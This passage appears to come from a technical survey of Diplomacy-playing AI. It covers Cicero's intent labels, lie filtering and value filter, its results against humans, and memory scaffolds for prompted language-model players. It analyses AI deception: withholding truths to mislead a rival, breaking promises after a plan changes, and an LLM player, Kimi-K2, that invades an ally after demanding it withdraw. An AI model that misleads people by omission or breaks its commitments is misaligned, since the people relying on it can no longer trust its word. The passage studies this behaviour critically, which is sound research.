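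| Convoy an army to Norway and move to the Barents Sea against Russia | Asks what the plan is for Belgium | Announces the moves to Norway and the Barents Sea | Asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway |
| Convoy an army to Norway and support France into Belgium, keeping Germany out | Offers support into Belgium | Asks whether Germany will block Russia | Asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway |

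Under the second plan, England tells Germany about the Barents Sea but doesn't tell Russia, the country it threatens. England asks Russia the same question about Norway as under the third plan, which doesn't include that attack. The question is truthful, since the army is going to Norway, but it leaves out the move that Russia would most want to know about.

Meta's team also considered intents that would set a message's tone, pick out particular orders to discuss, or include a third country's moves. The team decided against these because they are harder to identify in human messages and harder for a planner to choose. As a result, the planner can control which orders a message is about, but it cannot directly make Cicero ask a question, explain itself or reveal a secret at a useful moment.

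### Working out what people meant

The dialogue model learned from human games on webDiplomacy. The records of these games contain messages and final orders but not what players were planning when they wrote each message, so the researchers had to infer an intent for every message in the training data.

The obvious way to label each message, with the orders that the two players gave at the end of the turn, would teach a model to write false promises because players sometimes lie. Suppose Austria promises to support an Italian attack on Bulgaria and then orders its army to hold. This would pair a promise of support with an order to hold. A model trained on many such pairs would learn that players who plan to hold promise support, so it would write false promises even when the planner gave it Cicero's true plan.

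Final orders are also a poor label when players change their minds. In an example from the paper, England asks whether France wants support for its army in Belgium. France answers that the army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move instead. The final orders match England's second message but not its first.

Instead, Meta's team trained an "intent model" to predict orders from the board and the conversation, and used its predictions as labels. To label a message, they cut off the conversation right after it and added two invented messages, one from each player, both reading "I've entered those orders." The model then predicted orders as if the players had just agreed. In the label for England's first message, the French army stays in Belgium with the English fleet's support. In the label for the second, the army moves to Holland with English support.

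To predict the sender's orders, the intent model used every message that player had sent or received up to that point. To predict the recipient's orders, it used only the conversation between the two players, so that the label would reflect their deal and not the recipient's arrangements with others.

### The lie score

The intent model itself learned from human games, where some players said one thing and did another. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked for turns that probably contained lies and removed them from the intent model's training data. They had no human labels for lies, so they used an early dialogue model, trained without intents, to estimate how likely someone was to complain on the following turn. The lie score is

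L = max over i, j of Σ P(m | i writes to j, s′, D)

Here D is the conversation during the turn, s′ is the state of the game at the start of the next turn, and m ranges over a set of messages such as "you lied to me last turn." For each pair of players, the program adds up the probabilities that player i would open the next turn by sending one of these messages to player j. The score is the highest total for any pair.

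Suppose there are two such messages. After Austria breaks its promise about Bulgaria, the model might give Italy a 2% chance of sending the first and a 1% chance of sending the second, for a total of 3%. If Austria had kept its promise, the total might be 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but the absolute values matter little because the researchers ranked the turns by score and removed the top 5%.

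The method finds lies that a victim would notice and complain about. It would tend to miss lies that did no visible harm and could flag an honest player whose orders looked like a betrayal.

This 5% cut applied to the intent model, while the dialogue model still trained on messages from players who were lying. The labelling protected the dialogue model because a false promise of support normally got a label containing the support order, so the model learned from the message as if the player had meant it.

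To test the labels, the researchers marked 194 messages by hand with the orders each one referred to. For example, "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" refers to a move by the army in Munich. The researchers then counted how often the predicted orders included the marked ones.

| Version of the intent model | Predictions that included the marked orders |
|---|---|
| Basic order predictor | 77% |
| Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue | 87% |
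| With the invented agreement messages | 93% |
| With the 5% of suspicious turns removed | 97% |

The largest gain came from starting with a model already trained on Diplomacy players' messages. Removing the suspicious turns added four percentage points, or about eight messages in a test of this size. The test checked only the orders that a message mentioned, so the other predicted orders could still be wrong.

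### Choosing an intent during a game

During a game, the planner supplies the intent. For Cicero's own units, it uses only the single set of orders that Cicero currently plans to give, so that Cicero doesn't discuss one plan while preparing another. Before each planning run, the program also draws one set of orders for each of the two players from a model of what people would discuss at that point, and adds them to the planner's options. This ensures that the planner considers at least one plan that fits the conversation.

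Basing messages on Cicero's true plan makes coordination easier, but a message may warn an opponent about an attack. A hostile plan may also be unlike most of the dialogue model's training examples, because people rarely announce an attack to its target.

Meta's team could have let the planner choose a false intent whenever that seemed advantageous. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, an online essay, quotes Adam Lerer, one of Cicero's developers, as saying that the team abandoned deception partly because Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt later cooperation. Cicero accounts for a message's effect on the current turn but not on the relationship afterwards, so it would have underestimated the harm of lying.

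To choose the recipient's half of the intent, the program first keeps only orders that are at least one tenth as likely as the recipient's most likely orders, under both the planner's prediction and the model of what people would discuss. From these, it picks the orders that give Cicero the highest expected score. If no orders pass both tests, it uses the ones people would be most likely to discuss.

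Suppose Cicero is playing Italy and plans to attack Bulgaria from Greece. It estimates a 60% chance that Austria will hold in Serbia, a 25% chance that Austria will support the attack, and a 3% chance that Austria will abandon Serbia to Italy. The cutoff is 6%, so Cicero won't propose that Austria abandon Serbia, however much Italy would gain. If support also passes the second test, Cicero includes it in the intent because support helps Italy more than a hold does. Cicero then proposes support even though it estimates that a hold is more than twice as likely.

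The intent combines the orders Cicero plans to play with orders for the recipient that are closer to a proposal. The proposed orders often benefit the recipient because the planner gives more weight to orders that do.

The planner chooses orders only for the current turn. To save time, Cicero uses a model that imitates human players to predict the orders for later turns, starting from the planned orders for the current one. When Cicero tells a neighbor what it will do next year, it is describing what a person in its position might do, and the planner has not checked whether those would be good moves for Cicero.

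Cicero normally updates its intents after every message it sends or receives, but it could not always do so in its fast games against people, because writing one message took 10 to 30 seconds and players had five minutes per turn. The researchers used a separate machine for each of the six conversations and another to update Cicero's orders. Cicero reused an intent for several messages if nobody had written to it in the meantime. A message from France also interrupted only the machine writing to France, so a message to Germany could rest on a slightly outdated plan.

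### Deciding whether to write at all

Another model decides whether Cicero should write to a given player. It learned from human games when people send messages, and it uses the conversation and the board but not Cicero's intent. Cicero therefore doesn't stay silent to hide a particular plan, although the model may have learned that people write less to players they are about to attack.

The researchers found that the top 5% of players on webDiplomacy sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player, so they added rules to make Cicero send more messages. During the first two years of a game, it tries to write to everyone at the start of each turn. After that, it tries to write to any player it initially intends to cooperate with, such as through a support order or a joint attack. It has no similar rule for writing to players it plans to attack.

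### Did intents improve the messages?

Meta's team compared three versions of the dialogue model. The first received only the conversation. The second also received the game state, and the third, used in Cicero, received the intent as well. Each version wrote messages for 126 situations from human games. Two expert players judged whether each message was consistent with the board and the plan, and whether it was notably better than an average person's message.

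| Version | Consistent with the game state | Consistent with the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% | 8.02 |
| With game state | 84% | 83% | 29% | 7.94 |
| With game state and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% | 7.70 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the messages people wrote, and lower is better. Giving the model the board state did the most to make its messages fit the game, while giving it the intent did the most to make them fit the plan. Messages from the version with no information about the plan were still consistent with it 76% of the time, probably because many messages are too vague to contradict any plan.

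The experts had co-written the paper and picked the situations for being interesting, but they didn't know which version had written each message. The sample is small, so the difference between 84% and 87% is only four messages, while the gain in consistency with the plan is 12.

These ratings apply to messages before any filtering. About one in eight messages from the best version contradicted the game state, and about one in 14 contradicted the plan. Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, so without further checks it would have made such mistakes in nearly every game.

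### Removing nonsense

Cicero first screens its messages with 16 classifiers, models trained to tell real human messages from faulty ones. To create faulty messages, the researchers swapped the names of places or countries, or blanked out half of a message and had a language model fill in the gaps without information about the board. They also removed recent messages so that a normal reply would look out of place. Some classifiers specialized in detecting wrong numbers, misplaced negatives or bad explanations after words like "because."

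Cicero discards a message if any classifier's score exceeds that classifier's threshold. In a test on 362 messages, the classifiers together caught 83% of the nonsense. On the larger set used to choose the thresholds, they caught 90% of the nonsense but also rejected more than half of the sensible messages. They rejected 63% of that set overall, although experts had labelled only 24% of it as nonsense. In Cicero's games against people, they rejected 53% of the messages the dialogue model produced.

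False alarms matter less here than in many systems because the dialogue model can write another message. The larger risk was that the classifiers would let through only short, bland messages such as "ok." The researchers checked for this by comparing message lengths before and after filtering, and found that the median length of messages with at least 30 characters fell by only 1.7%.

Simpler rules handle other problems. Cicero doesn't repeat a message word for word in the same turn, and it avoids sending consecutive very short messages to the same player. A blocklist of about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game," stops it from making up details about a personal life. Other rules remove offensive language.

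### Removing messages that contradict the plan

The next filter checks whether a message fits Cicero's planned orders for the current turn. A model that predicts orders from conversation estimates how likely Cicero is to give those orders, first without the new message and then with it. If the message lowers this probability by more than half a percentage point, Cicero discards it. For example, if Cicero plans to move to the Barents Sea and the dialogue model writes "I won't go north," the estimated probability of that move should drop enough for Cicero to discard the message.

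The researchers set the filter's threshold using 1,013 messages from games that an early version of Cicero played against people. Experts found that only 20 of these messages contradicted the intent. The filter caught 13 of the 20 (65%), but it also removed 24% of the rest, or roughly 240 messages. Only about one in 20 of the messages it removed was a real contradiction. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed some of the filter's decisions in other games found that most of the discarded messages were not clear contradictions, but that many were generic or poor anyway.

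In the live games, the filter removed 19% of messages. The 65% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 20 contradictions. The filter may also be weakest against surprising attacks. If it works on plain differences in probability, as the description suggests, it can't reject any message when the planned orders already have a probability below 0.5%, so a false denial of such an attack would pass.

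### Withholding damaging truths

The third main filter screens out messages that are true but unwise to send. Bakhtin and colleagues compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who intends to play rock should not announce it.

The dialogue model writes eight candidate messages. For each one, the planner predicts how the recipient would act after reading it, then calculates Cicero's expected score if Cicero goes ahead with its planned orders. A message that reveals an attack lowers the expected score by giving the recipient a chance to defend.

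The filter applies only when the best and worst candidate messages differ in expected score by at least 0.007 (0.7 percentage points) or by a factor of at least 1.1. The researchers chose these limits so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. When it applies, Cicero drops the three worst messages and picks at random from the rest rather than taking the best one, because the estimates are imperfect and the aim is to avoid serious blunders.

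Suppose that three of the eight candidate messages to Russia mention England's plan to enter the Barents Sea, and that each would lead Russia to defend against the move. If Cicero's expected score is 0.190 after these messages and 0.200 after the others, the difference is large enough for the filter to drop all three. Cicero may then ask about Norway instead, keeping the attack secret without saying anything false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) treats strategic misleading by language models as deceptive behavior even when the models say nothing false. By that standard, the question about Norway could count as deceptive.

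The value filter does not check whether a message is true. A false promise to stay out of the Barents Sea might score very well because it would encourage Russia to leave the area undefended. Cicero relies on other parts of the system to prevent false promises, mainly the training labels and the check against the plan.

Human experts compared selected messages with rejected ones in situations where the filter applied. When they had a preference, they favored the selected message 62% of the time. Random choice would give 50%, so the filter helped, but it often removed messages that experts liked better.

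Neither the intents nor the filters clearly improved Cicero's results in simulated games. Against six programs that imitated human play, Cicero scored 32.0%. It scored 35.8% without the nonsense filters and 35.5% without intents or any filters, with margins of error of just under two percentage points. The researchers found that the imitation programs responded to the number of messages and hardly at all to their content, so discarding messages was a disadvantage. People are more likely to notice a contradiction, which makes these games a poor test of the filters. The evidence for intents comes mainly from the expert ratings.

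### What an honest message leaves open

Cicero's design makes it likely, but not certain, that what it says about its own orders for this turn matches its plan when it writes the message. The design does much less to ensure that its other statements are accurate. The intent contains no reasons, no feelings and no facts about other players' private conversations, so when Cicero explains why it moved or reports what Germany said, only the general filters can stop it from making something up.

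Cicero can also contradict its own earlier messages. In one test game, Cicero played Austria and suggested that Italy, played by one of the paper's authors, move an army to Venice. Cicero later told Italy that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice," and the player pointed out that Cicero had suggested it.

A more serious gap appears when Cicero changes its plan. Playing Austria, it might sincerely promise to support Italy into Bulgaria, then get a better offer from Turkey. It may then break the promise, because its planner only slightly favors orders that fit the conversation. No rule requires Cicero to tell Italy about the change, and if it tries to, the value filter may remove a warning that would help Italy react.

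Mike Lewis, another of Cicero's developers, described the system as "designed to never intentionally backstab" but acknowledged that it sometimes changes its plans. The essay that quotes Lewis also includes an objection from the commentator Gwern, who argues that honesty is a property of a whole system, so honest parts can still combine to produce deception. For example, Cicero might propose a move that leaves its ally exposed, with no plan to attack, then find on the next turn that an attack has become profitable. Each message would match Cicero's plan at the time, but the ally would still have been misled about how far to trust Cicero.

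Critics have judged Cicero's honesty more harshly than its developers have. *AI Deception* (2023) argues that honesty requires keeping a commitment as well as meaning it at the time. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) likewise counts a promise as broken if a player changes plans without telling the other side, even if the player did not intend to deceive.

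## Cicero's results against human players and what produced them

Meta's claim that Cicero plays at human level rests on 40 games it played against people between August 19 and October 13, 2022. The games were part of a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy, in which players had five minutes to negotiate each turn and could finish a game within two hours. Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero anonymously. It faced 82 people and sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play.

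### The league and the tournament

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. The second figure follows from the first, because the seven players' scores in a game add up to 100%. The other six players split the remaining 74.2%, which is about 12.4% each. The more useful comparison is with an equal share, 14.3%, which Cicero beat by 11.5 percentage points.

Cicero ranked tenth of 83 participants by average score. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game, and a single good game is enough for a high average. Among the 46 participants who played more than one game, Cicero came fourth, in the top 10%. Among the 19 who played at least five, it came second. The person ahead of it averaged 35.1% over 11 games, and the third-place player averaged 24.5% over six.

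The paper gives no margin of error for these scores. In Meta's earlier no-press tournament, where Diplodocus ranked first, an average over 50 games had a standard error of about four points. If Cicero's scores varied as much from game to game, its standard error over 40 games would be about 4.5 points. With an error of that size, we could still conclude that Cicero was better than the average player in the league, but not whether it was better or worse than the two people nearest to it.

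Eight of the league's games also formed a tournament with 21 participants, which Cicero won. Each participant could play up to six games, and only the best three counted. This favors people who play often, since they can discard their bad games, and only six participants played five or more. A commenter on the forum post *Meta AI announces Cicero* links the win to an event called BlitzCon, where Cicero played under the name Franz Broseph. The North American Diplomacy Federation's *Fogel Tops Virtual Diplomacy League* calls the format the newest way to play at the time and mentions that Markus Zijlstra, one of Cicero's developers, had been promoting it.

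### How hard a test the league was

Most of Cicero's opponents had little chance to learn its habits. The 82 players played it fewer than three times on average, and 37 of them played it only once. Players could not see usernames during a game, so even those who played often could not tell which country a previous opponent controlled.

The players also didn't know they were playing a program. The website tells users that it takes part in AI research, but the researchers did not tell players that an AI was in these games. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they worried that disclosure would spoil the comparison. In an earlier no-press experiment, several people had said they tried to find the program so they could attack it. No message during the 40 games suggested that anyone suspected an AI, although one player wondered in a chat after a game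 whether one of Cicero's accounts was a bot. The researchers told everyone afterwards and asked for consent to publish their conversations.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On the Diplomacy AI* that this set-up suited Cicero unusually well. Five minutes is very little time for a person to think about the board and write to six others. A fixed end in 1908 rewards players who plan for it, and people often notice it too late. Anonymity matters most in his argument. People hesitate to betray a neighbor who may spend the rest of the game on revenge, and Cicero benefited from that hesitation although it rarely retaliated. Players who can identify the bot and know that it rarely retaliates can betray it with little fear of revenge.

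Bakhtin and colleagues partly agree. They suspect that time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes, and they expect longer negotiations to be harder for it. The time limit also hurt Cicero, which wrote messages slowly, but it could hold all six conversations at once. Mowshowitz is less convincing when he calls the planner "mediocre at tactics and lousy at strategy." He based that mainly on one game between a person and six copies of Cicero, and the results of Diplodocus, which used a similar planner, suggest otherwise.

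The strength of the league is harder to judge, because the paper gives no outside ratings for the opponents. Fourteen of the 82 had an average score of 0.0%. Cicero's own team included much stronger players. *Tanya Gill Takes Dipcon* (Hood, 2022) reports that Andrew Goff and Noam Brown, who both co-wrote the Cicero paper, finished second and third at that year's North American championships. Beating a blitz league is not evidence that Cicero could beat a table of such players in games with more time to negotiate.

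### Two dozen games in which people knew about the bot

Wongkamjan and colleagues removed two of these advantages. They told players in advance that a computer would take part and doubled the negotiation time to ten minutes per turn. They recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 per game. Games lasted about three hours and typically ended after 14 movement turns. The 24 games involved more than 200 hours of human play.

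Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but each game had only two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats across all the games, so its copies would have won about 14 games if every seat had had the same chance of winning. Twenty wins is clearly more than that, but it is not comparable to one program winning 20 games against six people each. The copies may also have found it easier to play with one another than with the humans, since they share the same habits of play.

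The number of centers at the end of the game gives a fuller picture.

| Country | Average centers, human player | Average centers, Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Cicero did better than the human players with every country, though its lead was very small as Italy and very large as Austria and Turkey. Some of these averages come from few games, as people played France 14 times but England only five.

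Players also guessed each turn which opponents were bots. Wongkamjan and colleagues scored the guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of bot guesses that were correct with the share of bots that players identified. The average score rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. People who had never played against Cicero before reached 0.77. The researchers conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know that such programs exist.

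That conclusion may be too strong. About two thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero, so a player who called all six opponents bots would have been right two thirds of the time and missed no bots. If the F-score measures success at finding Cicero, this strategy would earn about 0.8. Players' scores were low at first, so they did not start with this strategy, but some of their later improvement could have come from realizing how many opponents were bots. In a survey after the games, only 29% of responses agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs."

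### Measuring promises and persuasion

The players in these games exchanged 27,665 messages, too many to check by hand against the orders, so Wongkamjan and colleagues used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that represents a sentence as a diagram of who does what to whom. For example, England might write to Germany, "I will support you there," meaning Sweden. With the board as context, this becomes an order for the English fleet in Norway to support the German fleet's move from the Skagerrak to Sweden.

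Annotators converted 8,878 passages from older human games into diagrams. About half of the passages contained nothing about moves, and most of the others left something out, such as the unit's location. The researchers then trained a parser on part of this collection to do the conversion automatically. Training and other changes raised the parser's score from 22.8 to 66.6 on a standard 100-point measure of how well its diagrams matched the annotators'.

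With messages in this form, the researchers could find broken promises by comparing the orders players had committed to in messages with their final orders. Detecting persuasion also requires knowing what the recipient would have done without the message, so human players entered their planned orders before each round of negotiation. For Cicero, the researchers used its computed intents. For example, England has persuaded Germany if Germany planned to enter the North Sea but goes to Sweden after England suggests it.

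| Sender and recipient | Messages flagged as broken promises | Success rate of attempts to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

The figures on broken promises are rough. In a sample of about 4,800 messages, experts found 28 broken promises. The detector flagged 39 messages, but only 20 of those were among the experts' 28. It sometimes misclassified a conditional promise as a firm one, and it could not detect a false offer of alliance that named no move. The gap between people and Cicero is also based on few messages, with 63 flagged from people to Cicero and 53 from Cicero to people.

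The persuasion detector worked better. It was right 81% of the time and found 72% of the cases, so the difference in how often persuasion succeeded deserves more weight. Cicero tried to persuade about as often per message as people did, but people took up its suggestions about half as often as those of other people (10.9% compared with 21.1%).

Poor writing may be one reason, but there are others. The players knew that a bot was present, and many could guess fairly well which countries it controlled. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, even though the detector found fewer broken promises from Cicero. Cicero also tends to propose orders that its planner already rates as likely, so it has fewer chances to change anyone's mind. The measure also covers only orders, so it doesn't count cases where Cicero talks a neighbor out of a war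 that the neighbor was considering for next year.

People were also more willing to lie to Cicero, though it still won most of the games. They labeled 318 of their own messages as lies, a category that included hedging and false reports about other players, and 273 of those went to Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues report lie rates of 3.7% to Cicero and 0.6% to other people, but both percentages are shares of all human messages, and people wrote more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to one another. People labeled about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with about 2.0% of their messages to one another. The researchers attribute the difference to players believing that Cicero would not hold a grudge, the weakness Mowshowitz had predicted.

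### Talk or tactics?

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero owes its success mainly to strategy and has not mastered communication. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, is blunter in the University of Southern California article *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024), where he calls what Cicero says over a game "garbage" and credits its success to knowing what moves to make.

This conclusion claims both that Cicero persuades people less well than other people do and that talking contributed little to its wins. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, but it does not establish the second, because a player who persuades a neighbor only one time in nine may still do far better than one who never sends messages. Testing the second claim requires games in which Cicero plays as usual but cannot talk.

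The researchers compared types of messages in 180 games without human players, each among seven copies of Cicero. Four copies were silent, and the other three could communicate in one of three ways: ordinary Cicero messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old human games. Messages about moves had the best result, an estimated 0.2 more centers than random messages, with a 95% interval from 0.5 fewer to 0.9 more. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers.

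So the content of messages made little difference when Cicero was talking to itself, which is unsurprising because Cicero is hard to persuade. The interval still includes benefits of up to 0.9 centers, which would be useful given that an average player ends with just under five. The games also provide no evidence of how people would treat a silent Cicero.

In Meta's tests, reported in the supplement to the Cicero paper (Bakhtin et al.), one program played against six copies of another, for 280 games per pairing. The six opponents were either imitation programs, which copy human orders and messages without planning, or ordinary copies of Cicero.

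| Program tested | Score against six imitation programs | Score against six copies of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero, sending no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| Cicero, sending none and ignoring those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero, with a value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
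| Imitation program | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Diplodocus-High, silent | 11.3% | not tested |

All standard errors are below two points. Against the imitation programs, silence lowered Cicero's score by more than half, three times as much as a worse value function did. Excellent planning could not make up for silence, as the result for Diplodocus also shows. Against copies of Cicero, the worse value function had the larger effect, lowering the score by 6.1 points, while silence and ignoring messages together lowered it by 3.8.

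People probably fall somewhere between these two kinds of opponent. The imitation programs exaggerate the value of chatter, since the content of messages hardly affects them, but they learned this from human games, where friendly players write often. Mowshowitz says from experience that people write at length to allies and become curt with players they are about to attack, so a neighbor who goes quiet looks dangerous. If that is right, Cicero gained something from people just by answering them at length, even when the answers were ordinary. The league version of Cicero used the more talkative setting from the table's second row.

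The league games also provide some evidence. Bakhtin and colleagues compared the orders Cicero gave in those games with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had sent a message. They counted supports between Cicero and another player.

| Source of the orders | Supported moves that the other player really made, per game | Supports that changed the outcome, per game |
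|---|---|---|
| Cicero, before the turn's conversation | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Cicero, after the conversation | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Human players | 3.5 | 1.7 |

Conversation during the turn gave Cicero about one extra well-aimed support every two games. This was a real but small improvement, and human players still coordinated better. The comparison doesn't count any benefit from conversation in earlier turns, when Cicero may already have befriended the player it was now supporting. It also doesn't count attacks that neighbors decided against because they were on good terms with Cicero.

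### The control that nobody has published

No published experiment compares a talking Cicero with a silent one against people. Lee's article could suggest otherwise, because it follows the games against humans with games in which Cicero "couldn't send messages at all" and doesn't mention that all seven players in the latter were copies of Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues list a version with people as future work. They planned five to ten games in which Cicero could send only information about moves, to see whether it still won 84% of the time. With so few games, they could have detected only a very large drop.

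A proper test would enter several versions of Cicero at random in the same league, under the same anonymity. One would send its normal messages, and another would read messages but send none. Comparing the two would measure the total value of sending messages. But people may treat silence as a threat, so the silent version's losses might not reflect the quality of Cicero's negotiation. A third version should therefore send friendly but empty messages at the normal rate. A commenter on *Meta AI announces Cicero* suggested a similar test when the system came out, asking how the best no-press program would do with a "very mediocre chat capability" added. If the third version scored as well as the first, the intents and filters would have added little beyond friendliness.

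The evidence that Cicero's planning mattered is stronger than the evidence that its conversation didn't. Planning was clearly necessary, since an imitation program that talked but didn't plan scored 4.5% against copies of Cicero, and only 4.8% when allowed to write more. No one has measured how much conversation added against human players, but Meta's tests suggest it could have been a good deal.

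In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan et al., 2024), Cicero advised human players in a dozen games. With its help, novices could compete with experienced players and sometimes did better than them. Reading the advice could help even players who did not follow it. This suggests that Cicero's judgment is still useful when people do the negotiating, although its advice covered messages as well as moves.

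## Memory, relationship tracking and self-reflection for prompted players

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next. If a scaffold requests Italy's orders for fall 1903, the model can consider last year's truce with Austria only if the prompt mentions it. A prompted player also has no planner to compare possible orders, so it has to work out its strategy in ordinary text. The scaffold therefore has to describe the board, list each unit's legal orders, carry agreements and plans from one request to the next, deliver messages, and handle replies that the game engine can't use.

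### Earlier attempts

In 2023, *Welfare Diplomacy* tested agents that ran on prompted models such as GPT-4. Its variant rewards players for centers they own but don't use to maintain units, so all seven can do well if they disarm together. The agents played this variant with basic competence, and more communication was associated with higher welfare. Their main weakness was that less peaceful players could exploit them. The researchers examined one game in which Germany was the exploiter and another in which France and Russia were. High welfare among cooperative agents is weak evidence of skill at standard Diplomacy, where one player's new center is usually another player's loss.

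Every's *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (2025) describes an early failure of the scaffold that Duffy and colleagues later used in their experiments. The first version converted the map into tables of every region, unit and possible move, and these tables grew longer each turn. Games froze mid-move, and the models seemed to act at random, often against the rules. Sam Paech, one of the developers, asked whether a person could play from the same text, and the answer was no.

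The team rewrote the board description in plain language. It also added private notes and a record of how a player stands with each rival, both of which human players keep track of. The games then worked well enough to stream live. Because the team changed several things at once, this history doesn't show how much the notes contributed.

### What the model reads about the board

At the start of a turn, the scaffold turns the engine's data into a short description of each region where the player has a unit. Duffy and colleagues give an example for an Italian army in Venice. In paraphrase, with the abbreviations written out, it contains the following:

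- Venice is a coastal region with a supply center. You hold it, and your army is there.
- It borders Tyrolia, which nobody controls, and Trieste, which Austria controls. The Austrian fleet in Trieste can support or contest moves.
- The nearest foreign units are that fleet, one step away, and an Austrian army in Vienna, by way of Tyrolia and Bohemia.
- The nearest centers you don't control are Trieste and Tyrolia, each one step away.

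Ordinary software finds these paths, using separate maps for armies and fleets because an army can't cross the sea. The model therefore doesn't have to do a task that GPT-6-Sol did badly in the prediction tests by Ni and colleagues, where it had to recall the map.

The example has mistakes. Tyrolia has no supply center, and it borders Vienna directly, so the detour through Bohemia is unnecessary. The version that Duffy and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 leaves out the army in Vienna but still lists Tyrolia as a center. The mistakes may exist only in the illustration, but if the running program also made them, the Italian player might use a turn to capture a region with no supply center, and it would have no value function to correct the error.

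The prompt also lists possible orders. For each of the player's own moves, it names the units that could support the move, including foreign ones, but it does not list the foreign moves that the player's units could support. This matters for negotiation because it makes support easier to request than to provide. In the Bulgarian example, the Italian player would read that the Austrian army in Serbia can support Italy's attack from Greece, but the Austrian player would have to work out the matching support order from the units' positions.

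### From messages to orders

The players then negotiate, with three rounds per turn in the main experiments. In each round, all the models write at the same time and can send private messages to one another or a public message. The prompt includes instructions to answer recent messages first and keep up existing conversations. Three rounds leave room for a proposal, a reply and a confirmation, but nobody can accept an offer that arrives in the last round before the orders are due.

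Other designs leave less room for discussion. In Cogplomacy, Softmax's online Diplomacy competition for language models, all players write at the same time before a movement phase, and each sends one public message and up to six private letters. A player can answer a proposal only through its orders or in a letter before the next movement phase, when the position has already changed. An agent in this format needs a record of what it offered and to whom more than one that can discuss proposals at length.

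After the negotiation, Duffy and colleagues' scaffold prompts the model to summarize what the players agreed, what it intends to do this turn, how it now rates each rival, and its goals. The possible ratings are enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly and ally. The prompt includes a warning that the model will not see the full conversation when it chooses orders, so the summary must contain anything important. It also includes a direct question about whether the model means to keep its agreements.

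This part of the summary resembles Cicero's intent, but Cicero chooses its intent before it writes a message. The prompted player negotiates first and states its intent afterwards, so its messages may express a clear plan, a vague one or none. It can also decide in the summary to break a promise it has just made.

The order prompt includes the board, the possible orders, the goals, the ratings and recent diary entries. The model reasons in free text, then gives its orders in a fixed format that the program can read. Separating the reasoning from the formatted orders may help, since Every's lessons from the project were that step-by-step reasoning reduces made-up facts and that rigid output formats hurt performance.

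The scaffold retries any request that gets no usable reply within 30 seconds. If retrying fails, the unit holds or, during negotiation, the player sends no message. These defaults prevent one bad reply from stopping a seven-player game, but they make the record harder to interpret. A unit that holds may be defending a region on purpose, or the model may have failed to produce an order. A neighbor that gets no answer to its proposal cannot tell a refusal from a technical fault.

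### Which components have evidence behind them

Duffy and colleagues tested some parts of the prompt by replaying a single turn 30 to 120 times with different wording. This requires processing about one eightieth as much text as playing the same number of full games. Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model with a high error rate, played all seven countries.

| Component | When it changes | Failure it should prevent | Separate test by Duffy and colleagues |
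|---|---|---|---|
| Board description | Every turn | Losing track of the map | None reported |
| List of possible orders | Every turn | Invalid orders | Repeating it in short form helped |
| Order history | After each movement phase | Forgetting what rivals did | Leaving it out of the order prompt helped |
| Private diary | During and after negotiation | Forgetting deals and plans | None reported |
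| Relationship labels | After negotiation | Treating a proven ally like a stranger | None reported |
| Goals | After negotiation | Changing direction every turn | None reported |
| Retries and defaults | When a reply fails | A stalled game | None reported |

The result most relevant to memory is that more orders succeeded once the scaffold left order history out of the order prompt. This is surprising because the history, which lists every power's orders in earlier movement phases and their outcomes, should help a player judge who keeps promises. But the models tended to be influenced by the orders from previous rounds. The researchers also found that success rates fell as prompts grew longer. That correlation alone would not prove much, since longer prompts go with larger armies, which are harder to command anyway. The replayed turns are better evidence because the position stayed the same.

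The test measured whether orders succeeded during one turn, so it does not show that a player is better off forgetting the past. A player with no record of past orders might keep trusting the same liar year after year. A player can also leave the history out of its order prompt and still use it in negotiation, where a record of betrayals is most useful. A stronger model might also cope with the longer prompt.

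The evidence for the diary consists of examples. In one game, Kimi-K2 played France and demanded that Italy withdraw its armies from Tyrolia and Venice. Italy complied, and France invaded anyway in the spring of 1908. France wrote in its diary that the army in Tuscany was in position to threaten Italy, that a move to Rome would disrupt the Italian south, and that a fleet could support it. The plan is coherent, but everything in it can be read off the current board, so it isn't evidence that the model needed its earlier entries.

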